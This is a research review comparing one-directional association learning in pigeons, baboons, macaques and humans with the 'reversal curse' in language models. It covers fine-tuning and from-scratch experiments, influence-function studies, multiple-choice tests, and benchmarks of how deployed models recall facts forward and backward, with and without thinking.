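### Whether animals lack the link or miss the cue

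The extra training suggests a different reason for the failures. In 2008 Urcuioli argued that a pigeon may treat A1 as one stimulus when it appears first, as a sample, and as another when it appears later, as an option. If so, a backward test shows the pigeon something new, and failing it reveals little about whether the pigeon links the pictures in both directions.

On this account, matching pictures to themselves should help because it teaches the pigeon that the two versions of A1 belong together. Frank and Wasserman found this effect in 2005, and some other researchers have replicated it, while others have tried and failed. The training works when pictures appear one at a time, but pigeons that have to choose between two options still do not readily show symmetry after it. Urcuioli's explanation resembles the access reading of reversal failures.

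Chartier and Fagot tested whether training baboons on A–B made B–A easier to learn, which is the logic of Ebbinghaus's savings. This is a more sensitive way to look for symmetry than asking whether baboons can pass an unrewarded test. Twenty Guinea baboons, which could move freely between their enclosure and a set of touch screens, learned two pairs until they were 80 per cent correct on each. In the first round, this took an average of 64 blocks of 40 trials. Each baboon then had to learn either the same pairs reversed (B1–A1 and B2–A2) or crossed pairs that contradicted its training (B1–A2 and B2–A1). It later repeated the whole procedure with new pictures and the other kind of test.

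The baboons were right 54.1 per cent of the time in their first block of reversed trials, only just above chance, and 45.6 per cent of the time with crossed pairs. Compared with training, they needed about a third fewer blocks to learn the reversed pairs and about three quarters more to learn the crossed pairs.

The effect was larger for whichever pair a baboon had learned better. On that pair, the baboons scored 66 per cent in the first block when it was reversed and 32.5 per cent when it was crossed. Seventeen of the 20 got the first reversed trial of that pair right, before any reward could have taught them the answer. They made around 280 attempts at the crossed version before they reached 50 per cent.

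Researchers have interpreted these numbers differently. Chartier and Fagot conclude that baboons store two kinds of relation, one recording order and the other recording only that two things go together, and that they have imperfect access to the second. Others stress how far performance fell when the order changed, since no baboon reached the 80 per cent standard within the first reversed block. Both descriptions are accurate. The savings show that baboons learn something that does not depend on direction, but this learning is far too weak for them to use a pair backwards as people do.

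### Surprise in human and macaque brains

An animal might know that a pair works both ways but not act on it, perhaps because it has learned to respond in a fixed way. Van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues (2025), in *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, tried to avoid this problem by measuring surprise in the brain while requiring subjects only to look at the screen.

In the first experiment, 31 people and two macaques learned four pairs, each a picture and a spoken nonsense word. The picture always came first in two of the pairs, and the word always came first in the other two. Both species were therefore used to both orders, so a change of order would not be startling in itself. People watched one short video a day for three days and then lay in a scanner while pairs were presented. Most were correct pairs in the familiar order. The rest were mismatched pairs in the familiar order,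 correct pairs in reverse, and mismatched pairs in reverse, each making up a tenth of the total. If a brain responds more strongly to mismatched pairs than to correct ones, it has registered which items belong together.

People's brains responded more strongly to mismatches in both orders, across a wide network of frontal, parietal and temporal areas that included language areas but extended well beyond them. No region showed a significant difference between the learned order and the reverse. After three days, the macaques showed no sign of having learned the pairs. After two more weeks and about 960 further presentations of each pair, their brains responded to mismatches in the learned order, mainly in visual areas, but not in the reverse order.

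Spoken words may not suit macaques, so a second experiment replaced them with abstract shapes and gave the animals larger rewards after some pictures than others. Three macaques now learned the pairs within three days, but again only in the order they were taught. The 24 people in this experiment responded to mismatches in both orders, though less strongly than in the experiment with spoken words. Afterwards they rated how often they had seen each pair. They rated reversed pairs nearly the same as the originals, and much higher than mismatched pairs, which had appeared exactly as often as the reversed ones.

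People can show surprise at a mismatched pair without having a backward link, just as they can pass Sidman's test without one. Someone who has learned that a picture of a toy leads to the word "glishu" may hear a different word and then see the toy. The toy can bring "glishu" to mind, which conflicts with the word just heard. The human results therefore show that people recognise a pair in either order, but not that they can produce the picture from its name as well as the name from the picture. The macaques' lack of surprise is harder to explain away, because even this forward check would have produced a response.

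However, the study tested only four macaques, compared with 55 people who had spent their lives using words, letters and digits. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues doubt that this experience fully explains the difference, because infants of four to five months had shown surprise in both orders in an earlier experiment from the same laboratory. They also accept that order matters in some things people learn, such as the alphabet.

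### Reversing a pair when it leads to mistakes

The evidence that people pass Sidman's test was weaker than most researchers had assumed. Chartier and Fagot reviewed 37 human studies and found that nearly all had given participants some help. Many had left both pictures on the screen together, which removes much of the difference between the first picture and the second. Others had used instructions hinting that the pairs worked both ways.

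*Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training* (Navarro and Wasserman, 2025) tested people on a task that offered no such hints and put them at a disadvantage if they reversed a pair. Participants learned by trial and error to match pictures of unfamiliar objects with complex colour patterns. On each trial they saw one item, chose between two others, and were then told whether they were right.

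Some of the material formed a bidirectional network, in which object 1 went with pattern 1 and pattern 1 also went with object 1. The rest formed unidirectional networks, in which object 5 might go with pattern 5 while pattern 5 went with object 8. On some unidirectional trials, which the researchers called conflict trials, the wrong option was the item that would have been right if the pair were reversible. For example, a participant might see pattern 5 and have to choose between object 8, which was correct, and object 5. Someone who stored only one-way links and used them only in the trained direction should find these trials no harder than the others.

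| Group (20 people each) | Bidirectional trials | Unidirectional, no conflict | Unidirectional, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network of each kind | 92% | 81% | 55% |
| Two unidirectional networks | – | 71% | 54% |
| Two unidirectional networks, with a one-second gap | – | 75% | 58% |

The people in the second group never encountered a reversible pair, but they still did much worse when reversing a pair would mislead them. The difference remained in the third group, where the first item disappeared a second before the options appeared, so participants never saw the two halves of a pair together. It was in the expected direction for 19 of the 20 people in each of the first two groups and for 18 of the 20 in the third. Navarro and Wasserman had earlier given a similar task to four pigeons, which did equally well with and without conflict.

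As with the brain scans, forward links could explain some of this. Seeing object 5 among the options may remind someone that it goes with pattern 5, and that is enough to make them want to choose it. Whichever item reminds them of the other, people treat a pair as belonging together regardless of order, and they keep doing so through 480 trials in which the screen marks that choice wrong.

### Length, practice and expectation

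Long sequences and one-way practice usually occur together, since a long list takes many repetitions to learn, but free-recall results help to separate their effects. Murdock's participants saw or heard each list only once and still favoured the next word over the previous one, so a sequence can produce a forward bias without much practice. Repeated study alone did not make Kahana's students favour one direction with word pairs. The amount of competition from neighbouring items therefore looks more important than repetition, which seems to strengthen a bias that the sequence has already created.

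Much heavier practice may have a different effect, as Waugh's results on speed suggest. In an earlier brain-imaging study, people saw each pair of pictures 258 times, and only their early visual areas responded to mismatches. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues suggest that training this long may leave a rigid, low-level record of the trained order. Long training cannot fully explain the results for macaques, which failed to reverse pairs they had seen only a couple of dozen times. Among the baboons, the pair an animal had learned better was also the one it could reverse better, so stronger learning is not always more one-sided.

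A learner's expectations seem to matter less than either. Navarro and Wasserman's participants kept treating pairs as reversible despite having good reason to stop, and Wollen, Fox and Lowry's backward group fell behind even though it could prepare for its tests. Kahana sensibly cautioned that his participants knew they might be tested in either direction. No experiment described here changed people's expectations while keeping the study and the test the same, so none measured the effect of expectation alone.

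## Training experiments on language models

In experiments on people, the researcher chooses what participants study and in which order. Berglund and colleagues gained the same control by inventing facts and training language models on them in a fixed order. They then asked the models about the facts in both directions.

### Thirty invented people in each order

GPT-4 generated names and descriptions of fictional celebrities, which were paired at random. Thirty of the celebrities appeared only with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Another thirty appeared only with the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The last thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to give the models a chance to learn that such statements can be reversed. Each fact had 30 paraphrases per order, for a total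 of 3,600 short documents.

The largest model they fine-tuned was the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which they then asked about the celebrities in wordings it had not seen. When the question followed the trained order, the model gave the right name for 96.7 per cent of the description-first facts and the right description for 50.0 per cent of the name-first facts. The second figure is lower partly because a description is harder to match word for word. When the question reversed the trained order, the scores were 0.1 and 0.0 per cent. Smaller versions of GPT-3 and a Llama model from Meta did no better. Training a small GPT-3 on 100 facts per group, with 100 paraphrases of each, did not help either.

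These gaps are far larger than anything in the research on word pairs.

Berglund and colleagues also gave the model the description from each name-first fact and compared the log-probability of the right name with that of a random wrong name from the training set. They found no significant difference in any of twelve fine-tuned models, three at each of four sizes. In one of the largest models, for instance, the averages were −10.47 for the right name and −10.28 for the random one. With only 30 facts, the comparison could have missed a small advantage for the right name, but there was no sign of one, since the right name was slightly *less* probable in eleven of the twelve models. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves the same outcome for a simplified model, in which training on forward facts alone makes the right backward answer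 no more probable than any other.

Response availability, which misled psychologists for decades, could be distorting this comparison. If some of the random names came from the description-first group, the model had practised producing those names after a description, but not the right name, and this might hide a weak backward link. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem in a smaller experiment. They trained a Llama model on 30 wordings of the single fact about Daphne Barrington, then measured how well it predicted her name after her own description and after other people's. The name was the same each time, so it was equally easy to produce, and the model predicted it no better after the right description. This is limited evidence because the experiment covered only one fact and trained a prefix added to the prompt rather than the model's weights.

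### Instructions that mention the answer first

Another complication in the celebrity experiment is that reversing the question changes whether the model has to produce a short name or a long description. Berglund and colleagues removed this difference in an experiment with instructions. They wrote question-and-answer pairs, such as a question about a favourite childhood book with the answer "Charlotte's Web". They trained some models on instructions of the form "Answer [question] with [answer]", and others on "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". Both forms ask for the same behaviour, and all the models were tested by giving them the question to answer.

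Each training set had 1,100 such pairs. The models also saw an example of the instruction being followed for 1,000 of them, and were tested on the other 100. Llama models of three sizes got more than 80 per cent right if the instruction had mentioned the question first, and less than 7 per cent if it had mentioned the answer first. Even those few correct answers were probably due to chance, because an answer learned for one question sometimes suited a related one. An instruction learned in training therefore affected what the models did only if it mentioned the question first.

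### The same facts in the prompt

GPT-3, like GPT-4, can reverse a fact given in its prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 each celebrity fact, along with three worked examples of the task, and asked it to reverse the fact. They tested four model sizes in both directions, and accuracy was 100 per cent in seven of the eight cases and 96.7 per cent in the other.

That test is easy because the model has only one relevant sentence to reverse. Lampinen and colleagues made it harder by putting the entire celebrity dataset in the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the model still got nearly all the backward questions right. When they fine-tuned the same model on the same data, it got almost none right. The model received the same information both times, so the difference came from whether the text was in the prompt.

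The fine-tuned model's score is a little misleading. Lampinen and colleagues had the model choose between four names by comparing their probabilities, so guessing would have scored about 25 per cent. The model scored far below that because it always gave higher probabilities to names it had learned to produce as answers, whatever the description was. This is another, extreme case of response availability. A model with a weak backward link could also score near zero if this bias outweighed the link. The score is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning failed to make the facts usable backward, but weaker evidence that it left no backward trace.

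Lampinen and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on producing names. They trained the model on comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had it choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp." Having the facts in the prompt still helped more than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin. The nonsense words may partly explain the smaller margin, because Gemini also became much worse at using the celebrity facts in its prompt when they replaced the names with nonsense.

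Success with facts in the prompt shows that a model can apply the relation in both directions. It reveals little about how the model would store the fact, because the model can find the description in the prompt and copy the name beside it. Kahana's students, by contrast, recalled the first word of a pair from the second without the list in front of them.

### What fine-tuning leaves open

Experimenters control everything the model reads about the invented facts, so these experiments show convincingly that a model can learn a fact well enough to answer questions in one direction but not the other.

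These experiments are much less informative about how common reversal failures are. The invented celebrity facts are few, and each stands alone in a short document, whereas facts about real celebrities appear among much other information. The extra training on the invented facts was also brief and came after the models had learned nearly everything else. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that realistic pretraining might work differently and that a model might treat invented facts differently from real ones. They also point out that it is hard to prove a negative, since some untried form of training could always succeed.

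### Training from scratch

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) avoided fine-tuning's main limitation by training models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography opened with the person's name and gave six facts, including a birth date, a university and an employer. The models also practised answering backward questions about half of the people, such as who was born on a certain date in a certain city. Allen-Zhu and Li then tested the models on the other half, so unfamiliarity with that kind of question could not explain poor results.

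Accuracy was close to zero on all ten kinds of backward question, even the easiest, which supplied all six facts and asked only for a first name. It was still close to zero when the training text contained five differently worded biographies of each person, with the sentences shuffled and each beginning with the person's full name. A model trained on five shuffled biographies of each person could answer more than 96 per cent of forward questions. Using larger models or fifty times as many people made no difference to backward accuracy. It improved only when Allen-Zhu and Li placed the name after some of the facts in the biographies, which meant that the question was no longer backward.

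They conclude that models trained to predict the next token cannot do this kind of search unless the training text already has the facts in reverse. Templated biographies cannot support a claim that strong, but the result does rule out short fine-tuning as the cause of reversal failures.

Their models also had trouble with some questions that ran in the trained direction. A model that could give someone's full date of birth as "October 2, 1996" might fail when asked only for the year. In the training text, the year came after the person's name but also after the month and day, which the model apparently had to produce first. Similarly, if the biographies always named a person's employer before the city where they worked, a model asked for both did very well when it had to give the employer first and badly when it had to start with the city. This looks more like memory for an ordered list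 than for a pair.

### Which training text makes an answer more likely

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, started from a model's answer and estimated which training passages made the model more likely to give it. They used influence functions, which approximate how much the probability of an answer would change if the training data included one more passage. This let them study Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters without retraining them.

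For the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the most influential passages consistently mentioned the presidency before they mentioned Washington. To test whether order was the reason, Grosse and colleagues wrote passages about a fictional country, Astrobia, and its first president, Zorald Pfaff. Passages that mentioned the office and then the name strongly influenced the model's tendency to complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with "Zorald Pfaff", even when the wording changed a good deal. The influence was much weaker when the name came first.

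The reversed passage still had some influence, but only because it made the string "Zorald Pfaff" easier to produce. When Grosse and colleagues deleted the office from the passage and kept only the name, the influence stayed the same, so it was not evidence of a backward link. Asch and Ebenholtz had similarly argued that people's recall of an item depends on how available the item itself is, as well as on its associations.

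The pattern extends beyond single facts. When a model translates from English into Mandarin, the most influential training passages mostly contain English text followed by its Mandarin translation. Grosse and colleagues say that putting the Mandarin first reduced the influence at least tenfold. In the example they print, the influence fell less, from 0.116 to 0.030, but 0.030 is not much more than the 0.020 they found for the Mandarin text alone.

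These results have an advantage over those from the two sets of invented facts because they come from models trained in the usual way on ordinary text. However, an influence function only estimates the effect of a small change near the end of training. Grosse and colleagues say it could miss a slower reorganisation of what a model has learned, which might let the model generalise across word orders.

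### Newer models and richer training sets

Later models trained in the same way show the same problem. *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (Wu, Yang and Wang, 2023) repeated the celebrity experiment with Meta's Llama 3 and again found almost no correct backward answers. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* reports near-zero backward accuracy for Gemma 3, a small 2025 model from Google, on the celebrities and two other sets of facts.

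The same work includes a much tougher test of whether examples can teach a model to reverse facts. A model was trained from scratch on 20,000 simple facts linking 1,000 made-up items, and it saw 19,800 of them in both directions and the other 200 in one direction only. It scored close to zero when it had to reverse those 200. The 19,800 examples had not taught it that the remaining facts were reversible too, which is the opposite of the mistake that Navarro and Wasserman's participants made.

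Models do somewhat better on backward questions when the facts belong to a larger body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues took a real hierarchy of 110 animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense, and wrote 2,200 short articles about it. After fine-tuning on these, Gemini chose the right reversed statement more often than chance. They suggest that Gemini may have inferred the answer from related facts instead of reversing the one it had learned. For example, if a model has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, it can use the wings as evidence that an eagle is a bird. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* reports near-zero accuracy on a similar benchmark, but there the model had to produce the answer, whereas Gemini only had to give the right statement a higher probability than the wrong ones.

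Real facts are probably easier to reverse than invented ones, because a real person or place appears in many sentences that can give a model other ways to reach the answer. For the same reason, success on real facts is harder to interpret.

### When the model can see the options

All of these experiments either asked the model to produce an answer or measured the probability of one. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, added multiple-choice questions with four options. They fine-tuned six chat models on Berglund and colleagues' name-first and description-first facts, and tested every fact in both directions. The wrong options came from the same group as the right one, so the model had equal training in producing all four.

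| Question | Facts learned name-first | Facts learned description-first |
|---|---|---|
| Open, name given | 91.5–97.4% | 4.9–11.1% |
| Open, description given | 0.3–3.9% | 84.6–94.2% |
| Multiple choice, name given | 65.3–74.7% | 24.2–28.2% |
| Multiple choice, description given | 64.8–78.3% | 22.3–31.4% |

The ranges run from the worst of the six models to the best. For open questions, the score is the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the model's reply, so a wrong description can earn a few points for shared words. Random guessing on the multiple-choice questions would score 25 per cent on average.

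With the name-first facts, the models showed the usual reversal failure on open questions, where they could hardly ever produce a name from a description. When the right name was among the options, they chose it about 65 to 78 per cent of the time. Lin and colleagues take this multiple-choice result as a counterexample to the claim that language models do not understand that A and B are equivalent. They argue that the reversal curse is more likely a weakness in backward recall.

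The result does not require a backward link, because each option is a forward cue. Suppose the question asks who directed "A Journey Through Time" and offers Daphne Barrington and three other people. The model can recall the description it learned for each of the four names and pick the person whose description matches the question. People could pass Sidman's symmetry test by the same kind of forward lookup.

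The results were more surprising for facts that gave the description before the name. The models usually named Uriah Hawthorne when asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies", but they did no better than chance when the question listed his name among four options. Forward lookup should have worked in both cases, because the description in the question leads directly to his name.

Lin and colleagues propose that this happens because the models start from names. To test this, they asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer. The models nearly always began that fact with a name from the question or the options, and did so at least 70 per cent of the time even when the question gave a description that they had learned first. On the question about "Abyssal Melodies", for example, one model attached the description to a wrong option, writing that the composer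 was Xavier Pendleton, and then chose him. Before any fine-tuning, the original models also began with the name more than 90 per cent of the time on questions about real celebrities.

If the models do start from names, the description-first facts are evidence against a two-way link. If training on "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne" had also created a link from Hawthorne back to the symphony, a model starting from his name would have reached the right description and chosen him as often as it chose Barrington. One-way links and a tendency to start from names fit all four multiple-choice results in the table, while two-way links and the same tendency fit only two.

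The habit is less certain than the scores, because what a model writes before it answers may not be how it would have answered directly. Lin and colleagues therefore also looked inside two of the models and measured how strongly names and descriptions in the question affected the choice. Names had more effect in the middle and later layers. The researchers suspect, but do not know, that the models picked up the habit from ordinary text. They also found the same pattern with facts about invented novels and their plots, where the models could answer multiple-choice questions only from facts that gave the title first. Two models with 70 billion parameters behaved like the smaller ones, and multiple-choice accuracy stayed at chance even after 20 passes through the description-first facts instead of three.

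Having the models write down a fact before answering changed their scores in a way that forward lookup could explain. With the name-first facts, the four models' accuracy rose from about 67 per cent to between 79 and 97 per cent when the question gave a name, but fell from around 70 per cent to between 33 and 60 per cent when it gave a description. The model has one name to look up when the question gives a name, but four when it gives a description. Because the prompt asks for only one fact, the model may choose one of the four names before checking the others. Lin and colleagues do not test this explanation, but a prompt that asked for a fact about every option would be a simple way to do so.

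The models cannot simply be choosing names and descriptions they have often seen together, because the description-first facts paired them just as often and the models could not use those facts. But the models may still be following a learned sequence of words from name to description without understanding the relation between them. Multiple-choice tests therefore do little to show whether a model has learned a fact it can use in only one direction or has not learned the relation at all.

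Language models, like people, sometimes recall something they fail to recognize. A researcher who used only multiple-choice questions would conclude that the models had learned nothing about Uriah Hawthorne, although they could name him when asked directly.

The choice of wrong options can also affect a test's results. Wu and colleagues report that BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions at once, is immune to the reversal curse, with about 99 per cent accuracy on reversed facts. BERT classified complete sentences as true or false, so its input contained both the name and the description. Wu and colleagues also made the false sentences by swapping in 30 new names, which, as they describe the data, never appeared in a true sentence. BERT could have done very well by learning which names appeared only in false sentences, without connecting anyone to a description.

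If the models succeed by forward lookup rather than through a two-way link, hiding the options should make them fail. Lampinen and colleagues came close to testing this. They used the same celebrities as Lin and colleagues and also compared four names, but never showed the names to the model. Gemini's accuracy was near zero, while Lin and colleagues' models reached 65 to 78 per cent with the names in view. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ and Gemini's preference for practised names lowered its score. A cleaner test would use one model, with the names shown and then hidden, and take all four names from the name-first group.

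## Measurements of deployed models

To measure how often people encounter reversal failures when they ask a commercial model about the real world, researchers have to test models whose training text only the developer has seen. Berglund and colleagues made an early attempt in 2023, which produced the Cruise case.

### Celebrities and their parents

Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. It answered correctly 79 per cent of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked it to name a child of each parent, and it named the celebrity in 33 per cent of cases. Because GPT-4 might name a sibling instead, they asked ten times per parent and counted one correct answer as a success. A note to one of their charts gives a lower figure, 28 per cent, which may be an average over the ten tries.

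The 79 per cent forward score is a share of all the parents GPT-4 was asked about, while the 33 per cent backward score is a share of only the 1,573 pairs in which it had already named the parent correctly. On those pairs, the forward score is 100 per cent by construction. Choosing pairs this way exaggerates the gap. If the researchers had started from the parents' names and kept only the pairs GPT-4 could answer, the backward score would have been 100 per cent and the forward score would have been lower.

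The parents are also poor cues. Most are known only because of their children, and many must share their names with other people, so a question that starts from the parent may be hard whatever order the model learned the fact in. Lockhart's nouns and adjectives raised the same problem in people, because one word was a better cue than the other. The prompt may also have encouraged GPT-4 to give up on unfamiliar names, since one of its three worked examples asks for Kathy Pratt's mother and gives the answer "I don't know". Berglund and colleagues say that a slightly different prompt might raise the score.

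"The Reversal Curse" also tests another possible explanation, that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals. Meta's Llama-1 models had received no such training, and they were also much better at naming the parent than the child. This result answers the concern about privacy training, but not the concerns about the obscure cues and the choice of pairs.

Another weakness is that the training text is unknown. *Anchor Function* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone could argue the question about Cruise's mother appears more often in the training text than the question about Pfeiffer's son, and that this would be hard to check. Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from this test tentative. The test is best read as a striking illustration, and its numerical result should be given little weight.

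### A benchmark of 2,150 facts

Calderon and colleagues chose their facts from Wikipedia instead of from a model's correct answers. A question counts as forward if it follows the order of the article. One article begins with the Scottish band Love and Money and then names the bassist Bobby Paterson as a founding member. The forward question therefore gives the band and asks for the bassist, and the backward question gives Paterson and asks for the band.

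Each of the 2,150 facts comes with ten questions:

- Two test whether the model has encoded the fact. One gives it the article up to the point where Paterson's name should appear and has it continue, and the other follows the same text with a question.
- Four test whether it knows the fact without the article. Two are forward and two backward, with one of each close to the article's wording and one more conversational.
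- Four repeat those questions with a choice of four answers.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, and a filter based on web searches removed facts whose questions had more than one right answer. Calderon and colleagues then asked 13 models from Google and OpenAI all the remaining questions, with and without thinking, and collected eight answers each time, about 4.5 million in total.

As before, a fact counts as encoded if either article-based prompt usually works, and as known only if all four plain questions do. The results for six of the models follow.

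| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 (1 billion parameters) | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the strongest models have stored nearly all these facts and that most of their errors are failures to recall them. This is probably right as a broad claim, but part of the gap comes from the definitions, which set a higher bar for "known" than for "stored". If a model passed each of the four plain questions on 92 per cent of facts, and its failures were independent across questions, it would count as knowing only about 72 per cent of them. Real failures overlap more, so the effect is smaller. The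 two article-based prompts also supply about 100 words of context and ask for the item that comes later in the article.

This problem affects the comparison of directions less, because both directions have to meet the same standard. Without thinking, GPT-5 could answer both forward questions for 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded, and both backward questions for 74 per cent. All of the 13 models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the backward questions. The gap persisted when Calderon and colleagues included facts that the models had not encoded, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

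The nine-point gap is very small compared with the near-total failures in the fine-tuning experiments. It is also smaller than the effect of a fact's obscurity. Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6 per cent of the encoded facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages, but 63.3 per cent of those from the least visited fifth.

The gap may be so small because the model can answer many of the backward questions without reversing a fact. Other websites repeat much of what Wikipedia contains, presumably sometimes in the opposite order. The backward questions also tend to include extra clues, since each needs a unique answer. For example, the benchmark includes the fact that the film *There's Still Tomorrow* premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival. Many films could have premiered there, so the backward question adds that Paola Cortellesi directed this one. A model can get from Cortellesi to her film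 without knowing where it premiered. Nine points is therefore a fair estimate of how much worse GPT-5 does on backward questions of this sort, but the gap is probably larger for facts it has read in only one order.

### Whether the stored link runs both ways

On multiple-choice questions, the backward disadvantage disappeared. Nine of the 13 models did better on the backward questions than on the forward ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models associate the two items in both directions but have trouble producing one of them. In a summary published in August 2026, they describe the reversal curse as a recall problem.

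However, a model can answer these questions correctly without a two-way link, because the option Love and Money is a forward cue to Paterson. Some backward questions may also be easy because their wrong options are easy to eliminate. For example, one wrong option in the Paterson question is Friends Again, which the question has already named as the band his colleagues had left.

Kahana's method for word pairs is a better test because it checks whether forward and backward recall succeed on the *same* facts. Calderon and colleagues do not report this overlap, but their other figures for GPT-5 imply it. The model had encoded 95.3 per cent of the facts. For 61.6 per cent of all facts, it had encoded the fact and could answer all four plain questions, which is about 65 per cent of the encoded facts. Subtracting this last share from the score for each direction gives the remaining cells.

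| GPT-5, encoded facts, no thinking | Backward right | Backward wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Forward right** | 65% | 18% |
| **Forward wrong** | 9% | 8% |

GPT-5 was right in both directions for 65 per cent of the facts, not much more than the 61 per cent or so expected if success in one direction were independent of success in the other. Yule's *Q* is about .5, while Kahana's students averaged .91 when the direction changed between tests. One would not expect this if GPT-5 stored each fact as a single unit that it could reach equally well from either end.

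The comparison with the students is rough, though. Kahana used the same two words as cues in both directions, whereas the Wikipedia questions carry different amounts of extra information, which alone would lower *Q*. The comparison also lacks a control, which would be a measure of how well GPT-5's answers to two forward questions agree. And the estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap, since one percentage point changes *Q* by about .1. The table therefore does not prove that GPT-5 has separate links, but it makes the claim that the links must be two-way much less appealing.

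A simple one-way account also doesn't easily explain the 9 per cent of facts that GPT-5 could recall only backward. A model trained on each fact only in Wikipedia's order should not recall any of them only backward, unless the extra details in the question gave the answer away. More likely, GPT-5's training data included some of these facts in the other order, or the backward question was easier for reasons unrelated to direction.

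Calderon and colleagues also compared the two wordings of each question and found no significant difference in 104 comparisons across models and formats. Finding a wording that works where another fails would support the access reading, but these results don't show one. However, the study compared only two wordings, and an average can hide individual facts for which the wording mattered.

### How thinking helps

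With thinking turned on, GPT-5 gained 12 points on forward questions and 19 on backward ones, which reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. Thinking narrowed the gap in 9 of the 13 models. It generally did not narrow it in the Gemma 3 models, which have no special training in thinking and were only prompted to reason step by step.

Calderon and colleagues distinguish three possible causes. They rule out more varied answers as the main cause for models trained to think, because these models also became more consistent, giving the right answer on nearly all eight tries more often than before. The Gemma models became less consistent when prompted to reason, so more varied answers may well explain their results.

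Of the two remaining explanations, retrieval and inference, Calderon and colleagues favour retrieval, mainly because thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that a model had encoded but did not know, and fewer than 20 per cent of those it had not encoded. They add that each question requires only one fact, so there is little for a model to infer.

This argument counts against inference from *other* facts, but not against a forward search, in which the model might go through Glasgow bands of the 1980s until it reaches Paterson's. Such a search succeeds only if the model has stored the forward fact, so it too would help mainly with encoded facts. The one-way reading and the access reading therefore lead to the same prediction here.

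### What models write while they think

Reading what models write would give more direct evidence. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) did this in *Thinking to Recall*, using three models that can answer with thinking on or off and two sets of 1,000 short factual questions. They did not separate the questions by direction, so their results bear on backward recall only by analogy. They found that the thinking tended to consist of candidate answers, related facts or descriptions of a search that the model could not carry out, and rarely contained step-by-step deduction.

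Some of the benefit did not depend on what the model wrote. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6 per cent without thinking to 26.2 per cent on one set of questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on the other. Writing the phrase only once helped less, which suggests that the model used the extra text for more computation. On the first set, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and then declined, and it never matched the benefit of real thinking.

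The rest seems to come from the facts the model recalls along the way. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the model the others as a list. The list helped more than filler of similar length, even with thinking turned off. On one set of questions, the list worked as well as the original thinking it replaced.

The researchers call this factual priming, after the idea that thinking of one concept makes related ones easier for people to recall. Their main example looks more like reciting a list. The model gave the wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal without thinking. When it could think, it listed the kings in order and arrived at Birendra. It also answered correctly when the researchers gave it the list without the statement that Birendra was the tenth king. When they gave it filler of similar length, it named the seventh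 king.

Both mechanisms could help with backward questions. If filler alone closed the gap between GPT-5's forward and backward scores, that would support the access reading, because the model would not need to write out candidates. It could still be checking them silently, however. If the gap closed only when the model wrote down candidates, forward search would be the better explanation. Neither team ran this experiment, which would need only Calderon and colleagues' questions and Gekhman and colleagues' filler.

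Recalling facts on the way to an answer is also risky, because some of them will be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in each reasoning trace. When all the facts were correct, the final answer was right 41.4 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 71.1 per cent on the other. When at least one was false, these figures fell to 26.4 and 32.2 per cent. Part of the drop arises because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. A model searching forward would face the same risk, since one false memory about a candidate can make it accept the wrong person or reject the right one.

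These results may understate how far thinking can improve recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models (2026)* reports that models trained to reason do not use their best reasoning for recall by default. Telling them to think step by step, which they do not need for mathematics or coding, improves their recall, and further training can improve it more.

The size of the gap in the newest models is uncertain. Calderon and colleagues' August 2026 summary covers the same 13 models as their original work in February, the latest being GPT-5.2 and the Gemini 3 models. Their results make it likely that later models that think before answering will show only a small gap on well-documented facts. The results are less informative about obscure facts, or about models run with thinking turned off to save time and money.

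### Finding an earlier line

The gap is much larger for passages that a model has learned word for word. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 lines from 20 poems, and it produced the next line 95 per cent of the time and the previous line 5 per cent of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar contrast with *Pride and Prejudice*, where GPT-4 gave the next sentence with 65.9 per cent accuracy and the previous one with 0.8 per cent. They offer this only as an illustration, because they could not control what GPT-4 had read.

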